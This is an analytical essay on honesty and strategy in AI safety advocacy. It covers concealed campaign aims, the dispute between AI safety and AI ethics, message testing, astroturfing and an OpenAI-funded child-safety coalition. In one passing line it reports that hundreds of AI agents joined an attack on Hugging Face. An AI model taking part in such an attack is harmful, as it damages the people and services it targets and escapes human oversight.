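| Asked why she started the group: "My daughter is 13, and she talks to a chatbot every night." | Misleading with a true statement | Deceptive |
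| Asked whether the group has any other aims: "None. This is only about children." | Lying to protect a pretext | Clearly deceptive |

Rosa's beliefs, the bill and the parents are the same in every row, so the grades depend only on what she discloses. She can repair the second statement by adding a sentence before she passes round the petition. The third is harder to correct because the father who asked now thinks he knows her reason and will probably not ask again. After the fourth, even a suspicious parent has no further questions to ask.

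Rosa could lose a quarter of her signatures that evening by being honest about her aim. That figure doesn't measure how much a campaign loses when people discover such an aim later, but the parents who sign after hearing the first statement already know it.

### Do scientists, officials and companies owe more?

People expect campaigners to be one-sided, as they do lawyers in court. Rosa therefore doesn't have to present the best arguments against her bill, but she does have to be honest about its purpose. It is harder to say what honesty requires of a whole organisation. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on one political advertisement, and they may not all share the same beliefs. The organisation's instructions and plans are then better evidence of whether it is being honest than anyone's private beliefs. If Test It First told its speakers never to mention loss of control,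 it wouldn't matter much that some of them cared only about children.

Scientists owe their listeners more, because people consult them about things they can't check. If a committee asks a scientist which AI risks deserve priority, and she discusses only bioweapons although she considers an AI takeover more likely, she misleads the committee even if everything she says is true. She could give the same talk at a bioweapons conference without misleading anyone. Scientists also have to be careful with frightening claims they sincerely believe. Willison (2026) describes how the software engineer Bryan Cantrill responded when a former Anthropic employee confirmed that many of the company's researchers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cantrill warned against causing unjustified panic among less technical people, and complained that explanations of how it would happen always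 rely on vague extrapolation. Even if Cantrill is wrong about the risk, it is reasonable to expect experts to explain the reasons for their fears.

Officials need to be open about a law's purpose because laws bind people who never agreed to them. Officials can keep some facts secret, but voters and courts can't judge a law without knowing what it is meant to do. This duty concerns the government's aims, so a junior official who presents a bill on chatbots doesn't have to volunteer a personal estimate of the risk of extinction.

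AI companies have money at stake and know things about their models that nobody else does. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares them with the American cigarette companies that responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. On this view, extinction can itself be a convenient frame. A company could also both sincerely fear a catastrophe and benefit from talking about it, so its warnings alone don't reveal its motives. The public would learn much more from its test results, its incident reports and the laws it lobbies against.

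Leahy and Alfour accuse many company leaders of the opposite fault. They claim these leaders say in private that AGI development should stop, but don't say so in public because it would hurt them in the race. If this is true, it is worse than a campaigner's silence, since these leaders are running the projects they think should stop. Soares gives an example of what a candid leader might say: the race towards superintelligence should be forbidden and every AI company should ideally close, but the leader has joined the race believing that a rival would do worse.

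## Are AI safety advocates borrowing present-day harms from AI ethics?

An advocate can be honest with her audience and still be unfair to the researchers whose work she uses. Suppose Rosa tells parents everything about her aims, but relies on research about chatbots by people she never consults. They may object that she is using their work for a cause they reject. People in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative work, have made similar complaints about AI safety, where many people mainly fear a catastrophe.

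Critics make two charges against AI safety advocates. The first is distraction, meaning that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. The second is co-optation, meaning that safety advocates use those harms as campaign material while sidelining the people who studied or suffered them. An advocate who responds to the first charge by talking more about present harms becomes easier to accuse of the second.

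### A footnote in the pause letter

The fear of losing control of machines is older than today's AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people. By 2019, the study of AI had split into near-term and long-term camps, and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University were arguing that the split was a mistake.

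The dispute became a public feud in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. In the letter, which Daily Nous reproduced in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and risk losing control of our civilisation. The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

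All four objected in a statement that Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, and said they had proposed these themselves. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas, and that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. They wanted regulators to deal with companies that exploit workers and centralise power.

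Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone only means "we claim they're endorsing that sentence". That defence fails on its own terms, because the sentence was about the profound risks that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose, and the four regarded talk of such intelligence as part of the hype. The institute also said that it took present harms seriously and was grateful to the people working on them, but gratitude doesn't give those people any influence over what goes into a letter.

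The letter did mention nearer harms, and other critics objected to how it described them. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. For example, the letter raised the prospect of AI doing every job, while Bender and Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific American that August, were concerned about management software that already helps employers underpay people.

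Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, agreed with parts of it but not with its use of her research. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could make existential disasters more likely by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war.

### Who gets to call a risk existential?

Two months later Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existential" as his own. Gebru, the scholar Safiya Noble and 14 others answered in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They wrote that the risk is existential for a refugee who loses the chance of asylum because of a biased border system. This stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning in debates about extinction. Their other complaint, which doesn't depend on the word, was that Hinton received wide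 coverage and meeting requests from policymakers, while they remained marginal in consultations about technologies that they had studied for years and that had harmed their own communities.

In experiments on newspaper headlines, reading about catastrophe does not seem to make people much less worried about present harms. But a minister has limited time for meetings, and the experiments can't show whether discussing catastrophic risk leaves less of that time for present harms.

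Some critics accept that future risks deserve attention but object to who defines them. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams handling harms from existing products. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Alondra Nelson, who had worked in the Biden White House, also said in 2023 that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

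Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, warned that even support from politicians could backfire. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, had just promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable individuals. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, compared this with President Truman's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that language turned a campaign against racist violence into a programme for modernising the police. Chen feared that the language of "safe AI" would similarly lead to audits and reporting rules but leave in place the surveillance and weak bargaining power that make AI profitable. For instance, auditors might establish that a warehouse's tracking software works equally well on workers of every race without considering whether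 the warehouse should track them.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from another field, safety engineering, and weakening their meaning. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power, but thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI technologists now both measure the risks and decide which to accept, and use fears of China and of extinction to hurry AI into military systems. This criticism is fair for some companies and security hawks, but it poorly describes groups that want to halt AI development.

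### Money and ideas

Critics also ask how a once-marginal group became so influential. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community held together by online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Much of it grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2022 the community received a lot of money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which closed when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed later that year. The community survived, and its members now work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

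In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that philanthropists pay for journalism fellowships in major newsrooms, and that around a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake the views of people in AI safety for a consensus. She also says that the idea that building artificial general intelligence would solve society's problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. That funding mostly pays for building AI, so the comparison doesn't show how grants for preventing catastrophe compare with grants for AI ethics.

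DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper in which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. They trace the drive to build AGI to the eugenics movement, and argue that AGI's supporters use the language of safety to avoid accountability. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It is clumsy for this dispute because it covers both people racing to build AGI and people trying to stop them. The history of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. The claim about accountability is much easier to test. It gets some support when a company funds research on hypothetical future models while laying off the staff who handle complaints about its current ones.

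More recent criticism comes partly from inside AI safety. Transformer quotes the Brookings Institution's 2025 complaint that the field mainly serves technology institutions and rich countries. It also interviewed Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety. He said a solution designed without people like him was unlikely to benefit him. The article points out that content moderators in Nairobi and women depicted in deepfakes are among those most affected by AI and least represented in the field.

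### What would co-optation look like?

None of this yet shows that safety advocates co-opt present harms, since a field can be rich, insular and dismissive without borrowing anything. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke another community's concerns as cover without meaningfully changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. Finding it would require looking at who gets the money and credit, who is consulted, who can say no, and whose demands are dropped first in a negotiation.

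Academic papers offer some evidence on whether safety advocates credit AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and used a language model to judge how far each one engaged with the other field. They found that 95.4% hardly engaged with it. About 40% of the safety papers mentioned AI ethics and 25% of the ethics papers mentioned AI safety, mostly in passing. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright.

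Co-optation would probably show up in papers that raise ethical concerns alongside safety concerns without engaging with ethics scholars' positions. Only 72 papers were of this general kind, and about 48 of them came from AI safety. Most safety researchers were evidently ignoring AI ethics rather than borrowing from it.

One detail does look more like co-optation. Papers that engaged with the other field were more likely than the rest to discuss discrimination as a risk (42% to 50%, against 35%), but less likely to work on methods for making AI fairer (18% to 25%, against 30%). Someone using a harm as cover would be expected to name it without working on the remedy. But these papers include attacks on AI safety by ethics scholars, and the differences could be due to chance. The classifications are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their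 scores initially matched the model's only moderately, although agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their scores.

The two fields also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two. But the figure was still about 53% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research network are unusually well connected.

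These studies describe researchers, but the accusation is mainly about campaigns. A lobbyist can tell a senator about a wrongly arrested man without writing or citing a paper.

### Checking the deepfake coalition

The 2024 campaign against deepfakes is a good test case because ControlAI, which mainly feared extinction, led a coalition of groups that mostly had other priorities, including women's and children's organisations. The table also covers the open letter that ControlAI helped promote.

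| Question | What would suggest co-optation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the money? | Safety groups raise funds on the harm and spend them elsewhere | ControlAI ran the campaign partly to attract funding, then concentrated on superintelligence |
| Who got the credit? | Campaigners use scholars' names or work against their wishes | Joy Buolamwini, a leading critic of biased AI, chose to sign the letter |
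| Who was consulted? | Affected groups join after others have written the demands | Unclear, though a safety researcher was the letter's lead author |
| Who could say no? | Partners can't prevent a change of direction | ControlAI ended its campaign in June 2024, with no sign that partners had a vote |
| Whose demands went first? | Negotiators give up what affected groups want | Legislators punished people who share deepfakes but put no general duty on developers |

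The answers about money and control partly support the charge. The women's groups still had a deepfake problem when ControlAI moved on, and the Grok scandal had not yet happened. But the signers joined voluntarily, and Leahy had explained the larger strategy in TIME a month before the letter appeared.

The last row counts against the charge. Victims of sexual deepfakes got criminal penalties and rapid removal of images, but the duty on developers that people worried about catastrophe especially wanted disappeared. The White House's 2026 offer of child-safety rules in exchange for giving up state AI laws would also have ended the state rules on frontier models. In both cases, the safety advocates' own demands were the ones at risk.

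Discrimination has done worse. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, it dropped bias, among other subjects. Inequality also did poorly in the American message test, which gives safety advocates a reason to avoid the subject. So they borrow selectively from AI ethics, mostly choosing popular harms, some of which parents' groups and unions were campaigning on anyway. An ethics scholar who studies biased hiring may find that her new allies never mention her subject, so she has more reason to complain that they neglect her work than that they take it.

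### Shared policies, shared opponents

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argue that the feud mostly helps companies that want no regulation. They cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University, propose policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

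- more AI expertise in government;
- better ways to measure what AI systems can do;
- independent audits;
- a public system for tracking incidents;
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management;
- clear liability for developers.

This is a strong reply to the charge of co-optation, because nobody has to pretend to share anyone else's fears. But each item could serve only one camp, depending on how legislators write it. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, but a biased hiring tool would not count as one. And Chen feared that activists would have to settle for audits. Arnold and Toner could answer that audits produce evidence useful even to someone who wants to ban the product.

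Some people in AI safety go further and argue that the two camps have the same opponent, because the root problem is that a few companies can impose enormous risks on everyone else without oversight. In their view, it doesn't matter much how intelligent the companies' systems are, since even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if it controlled nuclear weapons. They want the camps to join forces to restrain the companies, much as fairly small coalitions have held back research on dimming sunlight to cool the planet. Unlike most proposals for an alliance, this argument credits AI ethics scholars with identifying the problem first. It is less convincing as an account of loss of control, which could also happen in a well-supervised government laboratory.

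A third reply is that AI safety never belonged only to people who fear extinction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a researcher who works on bias is already working on AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, draws on research about aviation and hospital care, where safety has always included ordinary accidents. A broad definition would make it harder to exclude people, but it wouldn't give them money or votes, and Chen would expect it to make their demands more timid.

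Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) recommend that AI safety and AI ethics start with shared research problems and leave aside, for now, whether their communities or philosophies can be reconciled. They find that the fields have the most contact over how to align AI with human values, where safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow values and ethics scholars ask whose values those should be. Cooperation on such problems seems sensible, but a safety laboratory could study fairness well without hiring or consulting anyone from AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out funding and lobbying, which are central to the charge of co-optation.

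### Safety advocates who want to stay apart

Some people who fear catastrophe reject the merger for their own reasons. One reader of Transformer argued that unemployment is a problem of AI governance, not AI safety, and that loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers, not billionaires gaining power. The reader also saw no sense in prioritizing the people most affected, because extinction would affect everybody equally. Although that is true of extinction, the precautions against it would affect people unequally. If AI development were halted, some people would lose their jobs and others would barely be affected, so it matters who helps to design the halt.

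Another reader feared that an alliance built around left-wing causes would alienate the American right, whose support any national law might need. This is a good practical objection while Republicans hold the presidency. Leicht's fear that a broad coalition would drop existential risk also looks reasonable, given what happened to the duty on developers.

Staying apart also has a downside. When researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes the community was making, insularity was one of the most common answers. Two readers who described joining or trying to join safety organisations from outside said that people who didn't accept the field's assumptions were made to feel unwelcome. A movement that treats newcomers this way will struggle to convince AI ethics scholars that it wants them as partners.

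### Priorities or power?

Part of this dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, and how much money and attention it deserves compared with wrongful arrests or underpaid workers. Evidence can change people's minds about this. In 2023 the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers called powerful digital minds "imaginary", a claim that became much harder to defend after hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not make wrongful arrests any less serious. More money for work on both catastrophic risks and present-day harms would reduce the conflict.

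The rest of the dispute is about power, and neither evidence nor a bigger budget would settle it. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million a year on preventing catastrophe and $2 million on present harms. Splitting the money equally would largely answer the complaint about priorities. But if the same trustees still chose every project and decided what counted as a risk, Gebru and the other signers of the 2023 letter would have reason to complain. They had asked policymakers to consult the communities that AI harms most, which is a demand for influence as well as attention.

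Test It First could meet that demand without changing its view of extinction. It could invite a bereaved parent and a researcher who studies children's use of chatbots onto its board, and promise not to trade away the child-safety tests without their consent. This would make some deals harder to reach, but it would let the people whose harm brought in the signatures stop the founders from using those signatures for something else.

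## What does it cost when the strategy is noticed?

AI ethics scholars and opponents of AI regulation have both noticed safety advocates talking about harms other than catastrophe. In March 2026, the opponents used research done for the advocates against them.

### From a funding appeal to a charge of propaganda

Social Change Lab was open about its British message test. On Manifund, it asked for $52,750, including $13,175 to recruit participants and $1,500 for a workshop with campaigners, and promised to make the results freely available. Someone from the lab had already written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests over particular harms, such as a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition error, had not yet grown into a movement, and that the lab's research could help one succeed.

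Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, wrote about the trial soon after it came out. According to Reletter's list of *AI Panic* issues, Weiss-Blatt presented it as evidence that "AI doomers" were changing their message because years of talk about extinction had failed. An earlier Weiss-Blatt article, as summarised by the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, accused two safety groups of testing phrases to spread fear and tailoring them by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" had worked better on Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

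Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company and invests in AI start-ups, then took the story to a much larger audience. Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, credits AI Panic for the tip. He says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Because warfare and the environment tested well, he tells readers to expect a flood of arguments about both. He adds that these subjects, along with jobs and children, deserve serious attention.

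Ng is right to object to a group that would say anything that works. But a message test can't show that a group is like that, because sincere and cynical campaigners would both want to know which arguments persuade people. Ng would need to show that a group had taken up a harm it didn't care about, or had exaggerated one, and he offers no such evidence about Social Change Lab. One of his examples of exaggeration is the environmental impact of data centres, and he has a point about some of the claims. The other is companies wrongly blaming layoffs on AI, which advocates aren't responsible for.

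Ng also compares the campaign to the fear of nuclear power. He says oil companies worked for years to create that fear, and that it led to millions of deaths from air pollution. Fossil fuel pollution has certainly killed millions of people. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl probably frightened the public more than any oil company did, so the fear of nuclear power is a poor example of what propaganda can achieve.

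He was also promoting a policy, a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development, but that doesn't make his criticism wrong. He suggests judging campaigners by whether they hold a consistent position or promote whatever sways the public at the moment, which is a good test. A safety group could pass it by giving every audience the same list of concerns, even if the order changed.

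### Doesn't everyone test messages?

Advocates can reply that all serious campaigns do this. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that AI safety needs an equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns audience research into free advice for climate campaigners. *Who builds this*, from Safe to Say, a small project that writes messaging advice, cites a clean-energy coalition that has tested messages on 60,000 people in 23 countries, and says that opponents of AI regulation have professional messaging operations too.

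Industries also campaign on other issues when that helps them. Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, organised a political committee for the cryptocurrency industry. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the committee's attacks on candidates never mentioned cryptocurrency.

This reply shows that a great many campaigns would fail Ng's standard, but it doesn't justify any of them. A better defence is that Social Change Lab published its test, which is the only reason Ng could criticise it. If campaigners respond to such criticism by keeping their tests private, the public will know less about how they choose their words.

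The criticism does not seem to have had that effect so far. Engagious ran its focus groups that summer and published its recommended script, including the order in which to raise the fears.

In September, a blunt warning about extinction reached more people than any tested message had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Obsolete reports that the post got more than 100 million views in a day. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2023, which had no public backlash against AI to build on. The view count doesn't measure support, and the news about Hugging Face had prepared people to listen. Still, Ng's claim in March that the extinction argument had largely failed and that "our community beat it back" now looks premature.

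Although Coxon had insisted that the post was not a marketing stunt, some people responded with conspiracy theories. Advocates who state the catastrophic risk outright can evidently still face suspicion about their motives.

### When real support looks manufactured

Leicht's essay against building an AI safety movement, published in September 2025, describes a harm that would fall on people who never joined one. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand campaigners mainly as a sign of what many other voters think. If politicians learn that an interest group recruited the campaigners, they no longer have a useful sign of what those voters think.

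Suppose a senator gets 5,000 calls about a bill and assumes that each caller speaks for 40 voters, or 200,000 in all. She then learns that a safety group recruited 4,000 of the callers, and decides that these speak only for themselves. Her estimate falls to 44,000:

1,000 × 40 + 4,000 = 44,000

If she can't tell which callers the group recruited, she may discount all 5,000, including the 1,000 who would have called anyway. Leicht thinks this could have happened in the fight over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws if safety groups had first spent money organising the populist right. Leicht adds that Trump administration officials were already watching where safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors.

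Opponents have since used this line of attack. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. The dates don't fit that explanation well. In Pew's surveys, most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, two years before the Future of Life Institute began its programme to pay for online videos. Advocates can cite such figures to show that the concern came first, but only if they haven't hidden their own later efforts.

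Organised support doesn't always look fake. Trade unions organise their members' calls to politicians, who take the calls seriously because they know who the members are and what they want. Leicht's argument is therefore a stronger objection to concealed organising than to organising in general.

### When allies take over

Leicht also expects allies with more popular causes to take over the movement. People join a movement for a general idea and a few specific demands, and they often feel betrayed when its leaders change the demands. But people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have to keep changing their demands as the technology changes. A movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have nothing workable to ask for today.

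Progress on extinction risk is also hard to see. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and show their members why, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht thinks members will drift towards causes with clearer victories, such as restraining big companies or protecting the environment, until the original aim is just one of many.

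The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union avoided this because its supporters all wanted one simple thing, though for very different reasons. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no demand on that scale. Some groups now have one. ControlAI, for example, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. A single demand like that should be harder for allies to dilute, but it will attract fewer of them.

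As an alternative, Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or workers, and that the public doesn't identify as mainly about AI safety, partly because a controversy over one of them would do less harm to existing AI safety organisations. But these groups could also mislead the public about who controls them. If artists run a group and accept a grant from a safety foundation, the group is what it appears to be. If the foundation sets up the group, picks its demands and keeps its own name off the website, it is astroturfing, and discovery would harm AI safety organisations in the way Leicht wants to avoid.

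Leicht's wording rules out the second version, because it requires the groups to credibly represent their members' convictions. But funders would find it tempting, since it gives them more control. Funders could remove most of the doubt by naming themselves on a group's home page and letting its members decide what to give up in a negotiation.

Politicians can also notice when a group changes its language to suit them. In May 2025, Leicht argued in the essay series *Political Strategy* that obvious political opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, ran a six-figure advertising campaign that year with different messages for different political audiences. This is harmless if the messages are consistent. A group that tells Republicans that America must beat China to advanced AI, and tells Democrats that the race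 itself is the danger, will have trouble when staff from the two parties compare what they were told.

### Who pays for the message?

AI safety groups spend money on popular media, mostly under their own names. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, a figure the institute gives on its public application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, supported about a dozen creators on condition that 60% of their content during the programme covered AI's effects on society, which could mean either jobs or catastrophe. Viewers don't see application forms, so each video also needs to say who paid for it. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, draws attention to another Future of Life Institute grant, $500,000 for work that included "messaging cohesion".

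Funding journalism has caused more trouble. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, describes an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter through a fellowship. The Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits in the story, helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained, and NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

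Tarbell says it never directs what its fellows write, and OpenAI's complaint was about who had paid for the story, not its accuracy. Still, the missing note gave the company something to talk about other than its legal threats. The note needed only one sentence, which NBC could have included at the start.

The industry's side has spent far more and hidden more of its spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, has raised over $140 million. Its donors are public, but its offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its own, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented Chinese AI as a threat. The agency also offered a deal to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers such campaigns,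 and she wrote about it in *Wired*.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, also linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One mocked "doomers", while the other posed as one and shared a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. People who saw the second account could have thought worse of real campaigners for something the campaigners had not done.

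OpenAI says it has given neither group money or support. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife personally gave Leading the Future $25 million. Obsolete, which is very critical of the company, quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely describe the committee's wishes as what "OpenAI wants". If that is right, the company's denials have not persuaded the offices that matter most to its lobbying.

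### The child-safety coalition

The clearest case of allies discovering a hidden sponsor involves OpenAI, which used child safety, a popular cause that many AI safety advocates also use. In 2025 the company's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, a California chatbot bill backed by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed competing ballot measures, which they merged on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI's support for the merged measure was public from the start. Common Sense Media (2026) named the company in the headline of its announcement, and Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) covered it the same day.

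The partners then put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature, and a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of policy priorities. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that some of the organisations had not known. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* notes that neither the coalition's outreach nor its website had mentioned the company. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails misleading, but did not call them lies.

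Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, goes further and calls the coalition a front group. Both articles rely on the Standard's interviews, so the claim about what members knew comes from one newspaper, though an established one that spoke to several organisations. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and had received no reply when it published. Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and has a commercial interest in criticising age checks, also relays the Standard's report that the emails sent in February called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer.

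The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* repeats a local television report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition. That wording is misleading because OpenAI was the coalition's only funder.

Two of the 14 organisations listed as members left after learning about the money. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and refused to join. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), published a week after the story, he accused OpenAI of offering half-measures to quiet public outrage. But Golin already distrusted technology companies, and others had objected to the ballot measure itself. The privacy group EPIC (2026) had signed a letter in March asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure because it would limit families' ability to sue. Some of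 the hostility would therefore have existed even if OpenAI had identified itself in every email.

The exposure also didn't shut the company out of the debate. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom under its own name to support SB 1119, the new chatbot bill, three days before the Assembly passed it. A large company can probably survive such embarrassment more easily than a small safety group, because legislators have to deal with the company even if they don't trust it.

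### What do people do when they find out?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people react when they realise someone is trying to persuade them. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears warned some teenagers, ten minutes before a talk, that it would argue against letting teenagers drive. These teenagers changed their minds less than those who weren't warned, probably because they had time to think of counterarguments. Parents who have read that a child-safety group is "really" about extinction may similarly arrive at its meeting ready to argue.

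People often don't notice that content is sponsored. In a 2016 experiment by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, only 17 of 242 people (7%) recognised that a labelled article on a news page was a paid advertisement. Those who did recognise such advertisements tended to think worse of them. A sponsor who labels a video can therefore meet its duty to disclose and still leave most viewers unaware that the video is sponsored.

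Telling people who wrote a message doesn't always change how much it persuades them. In another experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Researchers told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far people's views moved. The result may not apply to hidden sponsors, because they usually have a stake in the policy they promote, while an AI author has no obvious stake in student athletes' pay.

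The sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le found in *Poisoning the Well* that revealing astroturfing can reduce people's trust in advocacy groups generally, including ones that did nothing wrong. If the same holds for AI advocacy, a fake parents' group could reduce trust in real ones, whichever side paid for it.

No published experiment seems to have measured how people react when they learn that an AI safety group has played down its main fear. Whether concealment works as a tactic depends on how strong that reaction is. Suppose 100 parents would sign Rosa's petition if she left out her fear of losing control of AI, and 75 would sign if she mentioned it. Suppose half of the 100 would withdraw if they found out later. If the probability of discovery is *p*, concealment leaves her with 100 − 50*p* signatures on average, which is more than 75 if *p* is below 50%. But if discovery also lost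 her group 75 signatures at other schools, the average would be 100 − 125*p*, which falls below 75 once *p* passes 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and concealment would be deceptive even if it gained signatures.

### Four kinds of loss

The evidence is better for some losses than for others, and the best of it comes from outside AI safety.

| What a campaign could lose | Best evidence | Strength |
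|---|---|---|
| The public's trust | Experiments on advertising and astroturfing | Moderate for hidden sponsors, untested for AI safety groups |
| Allies' trust | Organisations leaving or refusing to join OpenAI's coalition | Good that it happens, but from one case involving a company |
| Policymakers' trust | Reports from people who work in or around government | Weak to moderate |
| The movement's own clarity | Leicht's comparison with other movements | Weak |

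Allies probably react more strongly than the public because an organisation that lent its name has to explain itself to its own members, whereas a parent who signed a petition can forget about it. Even so, 12 of the coalition's 14 members were not reported to have left, perhaps because they liked its priorities or needed a powerful partner.

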